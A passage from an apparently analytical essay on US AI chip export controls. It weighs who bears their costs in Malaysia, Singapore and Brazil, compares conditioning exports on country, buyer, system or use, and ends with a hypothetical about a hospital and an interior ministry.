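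An index is harder to manipulate if it uses several independent kinds of evidence and includes some unannounced checks. Keeping the formula secret would also help, but then a country could not challenge an error.

### Who pays?

Country lists often hurt people who did nothing to put their country on the list. In The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026), Anwar warns that the restrictions could affect tens of thousands of workers. He is negotiating with Washington, so he has a reason to emphasise the harm. His figure also seems to cover the whole semiconductor industry, much of which assembles and tests chips and would not need a licence to import advanced ones. But the November rule also tightens checks on companies that package chips, so some of these workers may be affected.

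The datacenter business could suffer even if American officials eventually approve most licences. Nvidia had halted shipments to Southeast Asia by late November. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that the crackdown could end the region's datacenter boom. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a six-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American datacenter about $350 million over its lifetime. A similar delay might cost a Malaysian project of the same size a comparable amount. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, writes that the rule could also affect a supercomputer that Brazil's federal government plans to buy.

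The harm from a chip ban is harder to justify where a government already represses its people. Citizens of Tarsk have no say in how their government behaves, and a ban could also deprive them of better medical diagnosis or translation. They would benefit if the ban kept the police from reading their messages, but doing so takes so few chips that the police might get them anyway. Citizens could then lose the better diagnosis and translation and still be surveilled.

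### Countries, buyers, systems and uses

A government can attach its conditions to something narrower than a country.

| Condition on | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country | The five countries in the November rule | Customs officers can apply it easily | It treats a hospital and the secret police alike |
| The buyer | The Entity List | It reaches abusers in friendly countries | Owners can hide behind new companies |
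| The system | EU licences for spyware | It targets tools with few harmless uses | It misses general-purpose chips and models |
| The use | EU checks for internal repression | It comes closest to the actual harm | The seller must learn what happens after the sale |

The United States already combines several of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that a company based in China needs a licence for advanced chips even when its office is in another country, which is a condition on the buyer. The remote-access rule goes further, because a datacenter may need a new licence if it later starts serving Chinese companies on a large scale.

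Narrower conditions require much more information than identifying a country does. Malaysian officials, for example, did not know who was importing Nvidia chips into their country. A blacklisted company can register a subsidiary in a few days, and the authorities took more than a year to work out what Megaspeed had done. Someone can also switch a chip from analyzing medical scans to analyzing private messages by loading different software.

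Country rankings help sellers decide how much proof to demand from a buyer. In a country with independent courts and a free press, an ordinary buyer might only need to identify its owners and describe its plans. Where the police answer to nobody, the buyer might have to accept inspections and show that no security agency has access to what it bought. The seller should still be able to refuse an abusive ministry in a country ranked as low-risk.

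Renting out computing power gives a supplier more control than selling chips. A cloud company can close the account of a customer it finds tracking dissidents, whereas a manufacturer cannot take back a chip it has sold to the police. But to notice the abuse, the cloud company has to monitor its customers, many of whom have good reasons to want privacy. The machines would also have to be abroad, because a government could order a provider on its territory to keep the service running.

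Suppose a hospital in Tarsk wants 600 chips to read X-rays, while Halvia's interior ministry wants 600 to search its merged police and welfare records. A supplier following a country list based on present misuse would refuse the hospital and equip the ministry. If it judged the buyer and the use instead, it would want to help the hospital, but Tarsk's police could seize the chips, so it could offer computing time on machines abroad, with patients' names removed from the images. If Halvia still had an independent court, the supplier could also refuse the ministry until that court had approved the database.
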